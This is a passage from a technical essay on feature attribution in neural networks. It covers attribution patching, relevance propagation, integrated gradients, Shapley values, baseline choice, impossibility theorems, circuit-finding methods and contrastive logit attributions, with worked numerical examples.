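Ge and colleagues applied this to the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." At the second "Web", one feature helps the model predict "M". With attention frozen, most of that feature's activation came from features on the first "M". To explain why the head attended to that "M", they decomposed its attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The top pairs combined a "Web" feature on the current token with a feature on the earlier "M" that marks the previous token as "Web".

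Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added information of this kind to attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A pair's contribution can still differ in sign from its effect on the output. A positive contribution raises the attention score for a token, which lowers the output if what the head copies from that token lowers it.

Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for being unable to answer. Suppose an unable-to-answer feature has a total input of 2 − 3u, where u is the activation of a familiar-name feature, and lowers the logit of an answer by 5 times its own activation. When u is 1, the total input is −1 and the feature is off, so the path through it has a slope of zero. If u were 0, the feature would have an activation of 2 and lower the logit by 10.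 The familiar name therefore raises the logit by 10 through this path, but its score for the path is zero.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Attribution patching uses the slope of each attention weight instead of holding the weight constant. It estimates what would happen if we replaced one component's activation with its value from another prompt:

estimate = (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × slope on this prompt

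Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimate for every component. Testing each component directly would take a separate run. For Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, testing every MLP unit at every position of a 1,024-token prompt would take 2.7 billion runs.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many components that matter but get estimates near zero in attention heads whose softmax is saturated. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose attention scores differ by 6. The higher-scoring token gets an attention weight of 0.998, and the slope of that weight is only 0.0025. If replacing an activation reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls by about 0.5, but the slope predicts a fall of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recalculating the softmax with the replaced value and using slopes only for the rest of the model.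 The correction takes less compute than two extra forward passes and keeps the sign of the estimate.

The other kind of miss occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total effect is +1. Overestimating the magnitude of the indirect effect by 11% gives a total of about zero, and overestimating it by 20% gives 10 − 10.8 = −0.8, which has the wrong sign.

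A search for cancellation in Pythia-12B used a prompt about Barcelona and Spain and a matching one about Beijing and China. For two of the three MLP units that the estimates had missed most badly, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the size of the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among units with a direct effect. The third unit had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

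They block the slopes through one layer at a time, which breaks up the cancellation, and then average the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This makes the component harder to overlook but discards the sign of its estimated effect. The combined method, AtP\*, is therefore a tool for finding components worth testing. Kramár and colleagues say they focus on magnitude and recommend measuring the top-ranked components' real effects by replacing their activations.

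### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods, divides the output among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and repeats this until it reaches the network's input. In the basic rule, an input's share is proportional to its value times its weight. For a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input.

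If the network has biases, the result depends on how their share is assigned. If it is divided among the inputs, x gets a score of −1 in the small network at x = 2.5 and g = 0. This matches the change in output from x = 0, but only because x is the sole nonzero input and the output at zero is zero. At x = 2 and g = ½, the rule gives x a score of 3 × ⅔ − 2 = 0, even though setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

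Products raise another difficulty. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A common rule gives each factor of a product half of its relevance:

| Order of multiplication | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The scores depend on the order even though the function is the same, and neither row matches the effect of removing a factor, which is 24 for every factor. Gradient times input gives 24 for each factor, but these scores add up to 72, so no set of scores can both equal the removal effects and add up to 24.

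A study by You and colleagues then compared two versions of relevance propagation with the effect of masking each token in film reviews, using BERT, an older language model. On short reviews, the version that passes relevance through the softmax had an average correlation of 0.22 with the masking effects, while the version that holds the attention weights fixed reached 0.52. So leaving out an input's effect on attention can do less harm than estimating it badly, which fits what Kramár and colleagues found about saturated attention. On longer reviews, however, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.26. All four correlations are too low to rely on a single token's score.

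Recent work on MLP units uses a related method called relevance patching, from *RelP* (2025). As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, its formula is the one for attribution patching, but with the slope taken from a model with some parts frozen. Arora and colleagues use these rules:

| Operation | Treatment |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Constant divisor |
| SiLU | Constant ratio σ(a) of output to total |
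| Attention | Constant attention weights |
| Product of two activations | Half the usual slope to each factor |

The last rule makes the scores add up, but it has the drawback we just saw with 2 × 3 × 4. It also uses SiLU's ratio of output to input instead of its slope, so the score may have the wrong sign for the effect of a small change in a unit's total.

Arora and colleagues tested the method on the choice between singular and plural verbs. They kept the highest-scoring MLP units of Llama 3.1 8B and set the rest to their average activations. Keeping about 200 units preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Relevance patching found smaller sufficient sets than integrated gradients did, and it used one backward pass instead of ten. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that the two methods agreed on 44 of the top 50 units in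 a smaller model, Pythia-1B.

These results show that frozen scores are good at finding a set of units that together produce a behavior. A set can pass such a test even if some of its members have scores with the wrong sign, because the test keeps or removes them as a group. Arora and colleagues also changed the activation of one unit that their graphs linked to naming state capitals. In most of their 50 questions, this could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, which is direct evidence of what that unit does.

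None of these methods would correct the score of +5 for x at 2.5 by choosing a better slope at that point, because the slope there is already right. The score leaves out the slopes at smaller values of x. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) addresses a similar problem when adding a concept's vector to a model's activations. It integrates the slopes calculated at strengths from zero upward, rather than freezing the model at the vector's full strength, so the scores include the effects of gates that switch as the strength increases.

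## Measuring the change from a baseline with integrated gradients

In the small network f(x, g) = 3·ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(x), gradient times input gives x a score of +5 instead of −1 at x = 2.5 and g = 0, because it applies the slope at x = 2.5 to the whole interval from 0 to 2.5. *Integrated gradients* uses the average slope over that interval.

### The average slope along a line

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The analyst chooses a baseline input x′ and draws a straight line from it to the actual input x. A fraction α of the way along, the input is x′ + α·(x − x′). The score of input i is

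IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope of the output in x_i along the line, and the bracket in front is the change in x_i. On the line from (0, 0) to (2.5, 0), the slope in x is −1 for the first 80% of the line and +2 for the last 20%. The average slope is −0.4, so the score is 2.5 × (−0.4) = −1, which is the true change in the output.

For a ReLU network, we can also write the score in terms of path weights. The slope at any point is the sum of the weights of the open paths, so

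IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · Σ_p (share of the line on which path p is open) · W(p)

In the example, the path of weight +3 is open on a fifth of the line, so it contributes 0.6. The path of weight −1 is open on the whole line and contributes −1, so the total is again −0.4. The path-weight score counts both paths as if they were open on the whole line. Gradient times input counts each path fully or not at all, depending on whether it is open at the end of the line.

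Since the scores depend only on the slopes of f, two networks that compute the same function have the same integrated gradients. The rewritten version of the small network, whose path-weight scores were −1 and 0 instead of +2 and +6, therefore causes no trouble here. Some other methods that use a baseline do not have this property. DeepLIFT, for example, works backward through the network one unit at a time, using the ratio of the change in each unit's output to the change in its input instead of the slope. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that always have the same output:

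ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same scores in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second.

### Why the scores add up, and how many steps to take

The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called *completeness*. To prove it, write F(α) for the output a fraction α of the way along the line. As α increases, each input changes at the rate x_i − x′_i, so by the chain rule

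F′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(1) − F(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. In a ReLU network, we can integrate over each stretch between gate switches and add the results, because the output is continuous. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the scores for a ReLU network are the same as those for a smooth approximation of it.

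If only one input differs from the baseline, its score is the whole change in the output, so it equals the signed influence for that change. But then the integral is unnecessary, because we can get the same number by running the network with and without the change and subtracting the outputs. Integrated gradients are useful when several inputs differ from the baseline and we want to divide the change among them.

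In practice, software averages the slope at m evenly spaced points on the line, the last of which is the actual input. Completeness provides a check on whether m is large enough, because the analyst can compute f(x) − f(x′) directly and compare it with the sum of the scores. For the small network at x = 2.5 and g = 0, that difference is −1, and x is the only input that changes:

| Steps | Score of x |
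|---|---|
| 1 | +5 |
| 2 | +1.25 |
| 4 | −0.63 |
| 32 | −0.86 |
| 64 | −0.98 |

With one step and a baseline of zero, the method is gradient times input. With two steps, the sign is still wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear.

Errors that cancel can pass this check. For example, ReLU(x − 0.75) − ReLU(y − 0.75) is 0 at both the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1). A single step gives scores of +1 and −1, which correctly add up to 0, but the true scores are +0.25 and −0.25. It is therefore worth doubling the number of steps to see whether the individual scores change. This matters most for scores close to zero, where a small error can reverse the sign.

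### The sign belongs to the comparison

The score of x at 2.5 depends on the baseline, even with g fixed at 0:

| Baseline value of x | Output at the baseline | Output at x = 2.5 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All three scores are correct. The output falls as x rises from 0 to 2 and then increases, so the output at x = 2.5 is lower than at x = 0 but higher than at x = 2.

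The last row is negative for a different reason. Here x is below its baseline (a change of −0.5), which lowers the output. To find out whether the output rises as x rises, we have to divide the score by the change in x, which gives an average slope of −1 / −0.5 = +2.

### Sharing a change between two inputs

When both inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises from 0 to 2. h₁ turns on two thirds of the way along this line, so the slope in x is −1 for the first two thirds and +2 for the last third. Their contributions cancel, so x gets a score of 0. The slope in g is 0 and then 6 over the same two parts, so g gets a score of 2.

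*Shapley values* divide the same change differently. They come from work in economics on how to share a cost among the people responsible for it. We start at the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credit each input with the change in output when it switches. The Shapley value is an input's average credit over all possible orders:

| | x | g |
|---|---|---|
| x switches first | −1 | 3 |
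| g switches first | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 2. The first two rows are signed influences, since each entry is the effect of changing one input with the other held at a stated value. For x, these are −1 with g at 0 and +2 with g at 1. The Shapley value of 0.5 is their average, which is a reasonable way to divide the credit when there is no reason to prefer either order, but it isn't the effect of switching x in either case. Integrated gradients divide the credit as if both inputs had risen together at the same rate. They give x a score of 0 because its negative and positive effects along that line cancel, even though the output depends on x.

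Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree about whether an input gets any credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Since x₁ is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input, integrated gradients give it the whole change of 1. Shapley values give each input ½, because the output rises only when the second input is switched from its baseline value, and each input comes second in half of the possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues write that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other". The integrated gradient of 0 for x₂ does not give its signed influence, since lowering x₂ from 3 to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

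One reason to prefer integrated gradients for large inputs is that it takes less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even one ordering of them takes about 10,000 runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also used a list of desirable properties to argue that integrated gradients was the natural choice among methods that integrate slopes along a path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four corrected sets of properties that single out integrated gradients. These results help in choosing a rule for dividing credit, but they don't make an input's share of a joint change equal to the effect of changing that input alone.

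### Extending the scores to hidden units

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) extended integrated gradients to hidden units in *How Important Is a Neuron?* They define the *conductance* of a hidden unit h as the part of the inputs' scores that passes through it:

Cond_h = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h) · (∂h/∂x_i) dα

At each point on the line, the formula multiplies the derivative of the output with respect to h by the rate at which h changes. If no path skips the layer, the conductances of all its units add up to f(x) − f(x′).

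In the small network, h₁ and h₂ both rise from 0 to 1 as the input moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Their weights to the output are 3 and −1, so their conductances are +3 and −1, which add up to 2. We can also split x's score of 0 into +1 through h₁ and −1 through h₂, so x does affect the output through both units.

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three other measures for hidden units and found that each could be misleading. One was the unit's activation, which is never negative for a ReLU unit and so can't show the direction of the unit's effect.

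The second, gradient times activation, can be too small or too large. Suppose y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). At x = 1 the output has stopped rising, so y gets a score of 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline x = 0. The conductance of y is 1. (The paper prints max instead of min, but max(y, 1) isn't flat at that point.) For the opposite error, suppose y = x and the output is max(y − 1, 0). At x = 1.01 the output is only 0.01, but y gets a score of 1.01. The paper places x slightly below 1, where the slope is 0 and the score would be right. Dhamdhere and colleagues add that an extension of the example gives the wrong sign, as happens in the small network at x = 2.5.

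The third measure, *internal influence*, is the average slope of the output with respect to the unit along the line, not multiplied by the change in the unit. Suppose a unit computes y = −x and the output is y. As x rises from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The internal influence of y is +1, while its conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider the +1 an error. It correctly shows that raising y would raise the output, but it has the wrong sign for y's contribution here, because y fell.

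To test the measures on real networks, they switched off filters one at a time and recorded the drop in the output score. (A filter is a group of units that apply the same weights at different places in the input.) One network recognized objects in photographs, and the other judged whether a text was positive or negative. They used 100 inputs for each, and found these correlations with the effect of switching off a filter:

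| Measure | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The negative correlation for internal influence is evidence that wrong signs also occur in trained networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain it by two factors that conductance includes and internal influence leaves out. One factor, which comes from the word vectors, was mostly negative in the sentiment network.

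Gradient times activation did best in both networks. The paper discounts this result because switching off one filter at a time is very similar to taking a gradient, so the test favors that measure. This objection is fair if the aim is to explain the whole change from the baseline. But the test directly measures what removing a filter does on a given input, and gradient times activation is the better choice for predicting that. The comparison is also a little uneven for the image network, because each measure was tested on its own ten top-ranked filters.

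Conductance was better than internal influence at finding groups of filters that mattered. Switching off an average of 3.7 filters with high conductance changed the image network's answer. Switching off the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the answer for only 5 of the 100 images.

### Choosing a baseline

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a short proof that no method without a baseline can both give zero to inputs with no effect and make the scores add up to the output itself. A network that always outputs 5 doesn't depend on any of its inputs, so all the scores must be 0 and can't add up to 5. Gradient times input avoids this contradiction in ReLU networks only by giving part of the output to the biases.

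Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image. A near-zero output isn't enough by itself, because someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" was zero. With that picture as the baseline, the attributions for an elephant photograph would partly reflect the microscope picture's peculiarities. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the words' vectors with vectors of zeros. This doesn't correspond to any real text, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors.

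With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the photograph doesn't change along the line from baseline to photograph, so its score is zero even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

The choice of baseline can also affect how we interpret a sign. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applies integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. With a black baseline, the edges of the lesions got positive scores and their interiors got negative ones. Sundararajan and colleagues infer that the network focuses on the boundaries. However, the negative scores are relative to black pixels. A doctor would probably want to compare the interior of a lesion with healthy tissue, which could give the opposite sign.

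*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that every baseline carries assumptions about what it means for an input to be missing. One common response, according to *FRInGe* (2026), is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that analysts leave unstated, including the baseline. For example, a score of −1 for x at 2.5 cannot be interpreted without knowing that the baseline was 0.

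### Inputs that never occur in the data

The points between the baseline and the input may be unlike anything in the training data. A vector halfway between two words may not represent any word, and half an atom does not exist, although a photograph halfway to black is still a dim photograph. *WOMBAT* (2026) describes failures of integrated gradients in a test model that takes molecules as input. At some interpolated inputs, a small disturbance in one atom's activations spread through other atoms to the output, which made the slope spike.

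Behavior at such points can determine the sign of a score. Suppose g in the small network is a yes-or-no input, so it is always 0 or 1. Let b(g) be a function that rises in a straight line from 0 at g = 0 to 1 at g = ½, then falls back to 0 at g = 1, and consider

f(x, g) − 2·x·b(g)

This function has the same output as f on every real input. But on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the extra term lowers the average slope in x by 1, so the score of x falls from 0 to −1 and the score of g rises from 2 to 3. The Shapley values stay at 0.5 and 1.5 because they use only g = 0 and g = 1.

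Shapley values have a similar weakness when inputs are related. Switching only some inputs from the baseline can produce combinations that never occur, such as a photograph with half its pixels missing. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such combinations could distort Shapley values.

### A proof that the scores can fail

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers every method that is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

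A network with one input is enough to explain the idea. Take a baseline of 0, an actual input of 1, and two possible functions:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 2x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.75)

Both functions equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives x a score of +1 in both. But near x = 1 the slope of A is +1 and the slope of B is −2. Someone who knows only the score can't tell whether raising x a little would raise the output. We could also give x any score by changing the function's values near the baseline, while leaving the function unchanged near x = 1.

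The theorem has two main conditions:

- The baseline, or some of it if there are many baseline inputs, must lie outside the range of changes we are asking about.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behavior inside that range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

A rule might use an input's score to decide between two possibilities, such as whether the output rises or falls with that input. For each possibility, there is a model on which the rule is least likely to be right. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for any such rule, the probabilities of being right on these two models add up to at most 1, the total a coin toss achieves. But if the change is small enough, the ordinary slope at the input is a reliable guide wherever it exists.

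These are worst cases, so the theorem doesn't establish how often the scores are wrong in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also calculated an average over a very simple set of models, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For n = 2 and an input of 1, the slope is 2a − 1, which is positive if a is above ½. If the baseline inputs have a mean of 0 and a mean square m between ½ and 1, the score is a·(1 − m) − 1. This is positive only if a is above 1/(1 − m), which is greater than 2. The score therefore has the wrong sign for the slope whenever a is between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a rate between 25% and 50%, but their proposition as printed doesn't require the baseline inputs to have a mean near 0. With a single baseline at 0.8, for example, the signs would differ only about 2% of the time.

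They also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. For each input tested, they checked whether the average output was higher when the input rose by up to 10% of its range than when it fell by up to the same amount. They then tried to predict the answer from the input's score. Integrated gradients and SHAP were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Plain slopes did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images no method was clearly better than guessing.

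Integrated gradients may have done poorly partly because of how the test used the scores. The test predicted a rise in the output if the score was above a threshold, without dividing the score by the input's change from the baseline. One of the two baselines set every input to its mean, so many inputs were below their baseline. For those inputs, the sign of the score would be misleading even in a linear network. The other baseline set every input to its minimum, which avoids this problem. Its results were generally better, though often still close to guessing. Dividing by the change would make the test fairer, but the theorem would still apply because it covers any rule based on the scores.

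*InstaSHAP* (2025) responds that a SHAP value at one input describes the model only at that input, while these tests concern a whole neighborhood. If we calculate the values at many inputs, we get a function we can use to answer questions about the neighborhood. This works for A and B above, because the score at x = 1.1 minus the score at x = 1 is the change in the output. But we could get the same number by running the model at those two points. *InstaSHAP* also argues that the real limitation of SHAP is how it handles interactions between inputs, which tests that change one input at a time can't expose. The small network supports this point, since the Shapley value of 0.5 for x averages two effects with opposite signs.

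Another criticism, made in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), is that the theorem is unsurprising because nobody should expect a simple score to describe a highly nonlinear model. The paper proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead of single ones.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs to answer it. This can require many runs if many inputs may change together. In one of their examples, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs to achieve a detection rate above 90%.

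### Finding circuits

Researchers also use integrated gradients to find *circuits*, small parts of a model that can produce a particular behavior by themselves. A circuit consists of components, such as attention heads and MLP layers, and the connections, or *edges*, between them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges. It multiplies the change in the sending component's output when the original prompt is replaced with a second one by the gradient of the model's output with respect to the receiving component's input.

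In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced this slope with the average of the slopes at five points on a line between the two prompts' token vectors. Their method, EAP-IG, can find edges that EAP misses because the slope is flat on the original prompt.

An EAP-IG score differs from a conductance because it averages the slope along the line before multiplying by the component's total change. Suppose the component's output stays at 0 for the first 80% of the line and then rises to 1, while the slope of the network's output with respect to the component is −1 there and +2 after that. The component changed only where the slope was +2, so its conductance is +2, but EAP-IG gives 1 × (−0.8 + 0.4) = −0.4. EAP-IG scores also don't have to add up to the change in the network's output, so a completeness check can't catch such errors.

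Hanna and colleagues tested both methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They kept only the highest-ranked edges, replaced the values sent along the others with those from the second prompt, and measured how much of the behavior remained. When the task was to choose verbs that agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had about 1,000 edges, while EAP-IG's avoided this failure. In another task, one of two named people gives something away and the model has to name the other. Both methods leveled off there at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits based on the measured effect of patching each edge quickly passed 80%.

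EAP-IG's scores correlated above 0.8 with those measured effects on every task, and EAP's correlations were always lower. But EAP-IG's total estimation error was not consistently smaller than EAP's. EAP-IG was better at finding the most important edges than at estimating the size of their effects.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *MIB*, a benchmark with four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It has two measures for circuits. One is the distance between the circuit's behavior and the full model's, with edges ranked by the absolute value of their scores. The other is how well the circuit performs the task, with edges ranked by their signed scores, so an edge with a wrongly positive score can do damage. I compared EAP and EAP-IG on the 11 combinations of model and task, using the performance figures from Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) in *Findings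 of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*:

| Measure | EAP-IG better | EAP better | Equal to two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the full model | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Task performance | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the slope therefore seems to help most when the sign matters. The evidence for this is indirect, because neither measure tests whether individual edges have the right sign. On a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit, EAP-IG was slightly worse than EAP at identifying the right edges, scoring 0.71 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

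The sign of an EAP-IG score can also vary with the data. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that 9.1% of edges in one test and 6.5% in another had both positive and negative scores across ten samples. Its method keeps edges whose sign is consistent when the scores are recalculated on resampled data. Arad and colleagues found that the resulting circuits matched the full models closely. But some of the discarded edges may really help on some prompts and hurt on others, as x does in the small network, and removing them would hide this.

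Later variants haven't clearly replaced EAP-IG. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a set of tools for finding circuits, recommends it as the default. EAP-GP, which chooses a different path to avoid flat regions, takes about twice as much computation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists EAP-GP among the methods that improve circuits, but *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) found it worse than EAP-IG on both tasks and both models it tested.

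In some models, the plain slope used by EAP predicts measured effects better than integrated gradients does. *FlyHack* (2026) tested every connection in a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neurons, and compared the measured effects with the scores. When the scores used the tests' replacement value as their baseline, the rank correlations in two sets of tests were 0.813 and 0.762 for EAP, and 0.638 and 0.118 for integrated gradients. When the scores used a baseline of zero and the tests used values from another input, the correlations fell to 0.279 and −0.033 for EAP and to 0.218 and −0.061 for integrated gradients. The replacement value is therefore the better baseline for predicting the effect of replacing an activation.

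## Comparing with another output or another sample

Every attribution needs an output to explain and something to compare it with, and either choice can change its sign. For a language model, the output is usually one token's logit, which can rise while the token becomes less likely.

### How a higher logit can mean a lower probability

Because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, a token's probability depends only on the differences between logits.

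Suppose a model has only two possible output tokens, with equal logits, so each has a probability of 0.50. A feature then adds 1 to the target token's logit and 3 to the other token's. The target's probability falls to 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12. An attribution to the target's logit gives the feature a score of +1, but an attribution to the target's logit minus the other token's gives it 1 − 3 = −2.

With more tokens, the effect of a small change on the target's probability, p_t, is

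change in ln p_t ≈ Δz_t − Σ_s p_s · Δz_s

where Δz_s is the change in the logit of token s and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. So the target becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average logit, with each token weighted by its probability. In the example, the formula gives 1 − 2 = −1, while the true change is ln(0.12/0.50) ≈ −1.43, because the probabilities shift along the way. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, show how to make the formula exact for a change of any size. They replace each p_s with an average of its values before and after, (p_after − p_before) / (ln p_after − ln p_before), and scale these averages to add up to 1. Here the weights are 0.283 for the target and 0.717 for the rival, which gives 1 − 2.43 = −1.43.

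### Subtracting a rival or an average

Two common remedies are to subtract a competing token's logit from the target token's logit, or to subtract the mean logit over the whole vocabulary. Either subtraction cancels any constant added to every logit.

Subtracting the mean logit over the vocabulary doesn't require choosing a rival token, and it can make a large difference. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested a form of relevance propagation called AttnLRP on GPT-2 small, whose raw logits for the target token are around −100. The scores add up to the logit, so they mostly reflected this arbitrary offset, and their sum was negative on 99.5% of examples. They tested the ranking by removing input tokens from most to least relevant, and then in the opposite order. Removing the most relevant tokens first should lower the target's probability faster, but it did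 so on only 6% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from a random ranking. With the vocabulary mean subtracted, it did so on 99% of 300 sentences.

Chen and colleagues add that, after centering, the score measures how much a component raises the target's probability. This is too strong, because the mean gives an implausible token as much weight as the main rival. Suppose the model in our example has 998 more tokens, all with negligible probability, whose logits the feature doesn't change:

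| What we subtract from the target's logit | Score of the feature |
|---|---|
| Nothing | +1 |
| The mean logit of all 1,000 tokens | +0.996 |
| The main rival's logit | −2 |
| The other tokens' logits, weighted by probability | −2 |

The last row shows the method from *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022). It weights each rival by its share of the probability not assigned to the target, p_s / (1 − p_t). The result is the slope of the target's log-odds, ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)), so it shows whether a small change makes the target more likely relative to all its rivals combined.

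The slope of ln p_t is the log-odds score multiplied by 1 − p_t, so the two have the same sign for any single prediction. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which is about tracing predictions to training data, notes that this factor makes the slope of the log-probability vanish when the model is nearly certain. As a result, the two scores can have opposite signs when averaged over several predictions. If a feature's log-odds score is +4 where the target has a probability of 0.99 and −1 where it has 0.50, the average is +1.5. The corresponding log-probability scores are +0.04 and −0.5, which average to −0.23.

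Much of the evidence that subtracting the attributions of rival classes helps comes from image classifiers. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) describes a picture of a zebra and an elephant. Plain relevance propagation highlighted the same pixels for both classes, while the contrastive version highlighted only the animal whose class was being explained.

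Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated Wang and Wang's experiments on nine classifiers. They slightly changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the directions given by each score. Following the class's own slope, or that slope minus the mean slope of the other classes, mainly raised the class's logit. Following the class's slope minus the top rival's slope, or minus the weighted slopes of the rivals, raised the class's probability and the classifier's accuracy.

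In another test, they used a bird classifier and photographs with two plausible species. On average, the second species had 28.8% of the two species' combined probability. The researchers kept only the parts of each photograph with negative scores for the second species and blurred the rest, which should have lowered its share. The share rose to 40.2% with plain scores from Grad-CAM, a popular method for scoring image regions, but fell to 19.9% with weighted contrastive scores. Some of the rise may come from the blurring itself, since a damaged photograph contains less evidence for the first species. But the blurring was equally extensive for both kinds of score, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

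### Choosing the rival

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, brought this approach to language models. They call the predicted token the target and the rival the *foil*. Their contrastive version of gradient times input is

score of input token i = x_i · (slope of z_target − z_foil in x_i)

where x_i is the token's vector and the dot is a dot product.

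In one of their examples, GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Plain gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". The word "dog" favors "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" favors it when the foil is "walking".

Yin and Neubig tested the scores on pairs of sentences in which one known word determines which ending is grammatical. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than plain scores did, and plain scores were sometimes no better than random numbers. They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time without scores, 64.0% with plain gradient times input and 65.6% with the contrastive version, a statistically significant but small improvement.

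The best foil, or alternative output to compare against, depends on the question. Yin and Neubig compared the explanations for 10,000 foils and found that similar foils led to similar explanations. Female pronouns formed one group when the target was "he", and plural nouns such as "tabs" and "icons" formed one when the target was "page". A comparison with "tabs" can therefore help explain why the model chose a singular noun, but probably not why it chose "page" over "book".

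A positive contrastive score shows only that the target's logit increased relative to the other token's. Suppose three tokens have equal logits and a feature adds 1, 0 and 3 to them. The first token's logit increases relative to the second's, but its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.11. To find out whether a token became more likely overall, we need its log-odds.

To explain a model's mistakes, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, located the earliest token at which the answer went wrong. The rival was the highest-ranked token in the model's top ten at that position that would put the answer back on a correct course. If none would, they tried the top ten of a stronger model from the same family, and if that failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the rival's by more than 1, because rounding alone could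 produce differences of about 0.5.

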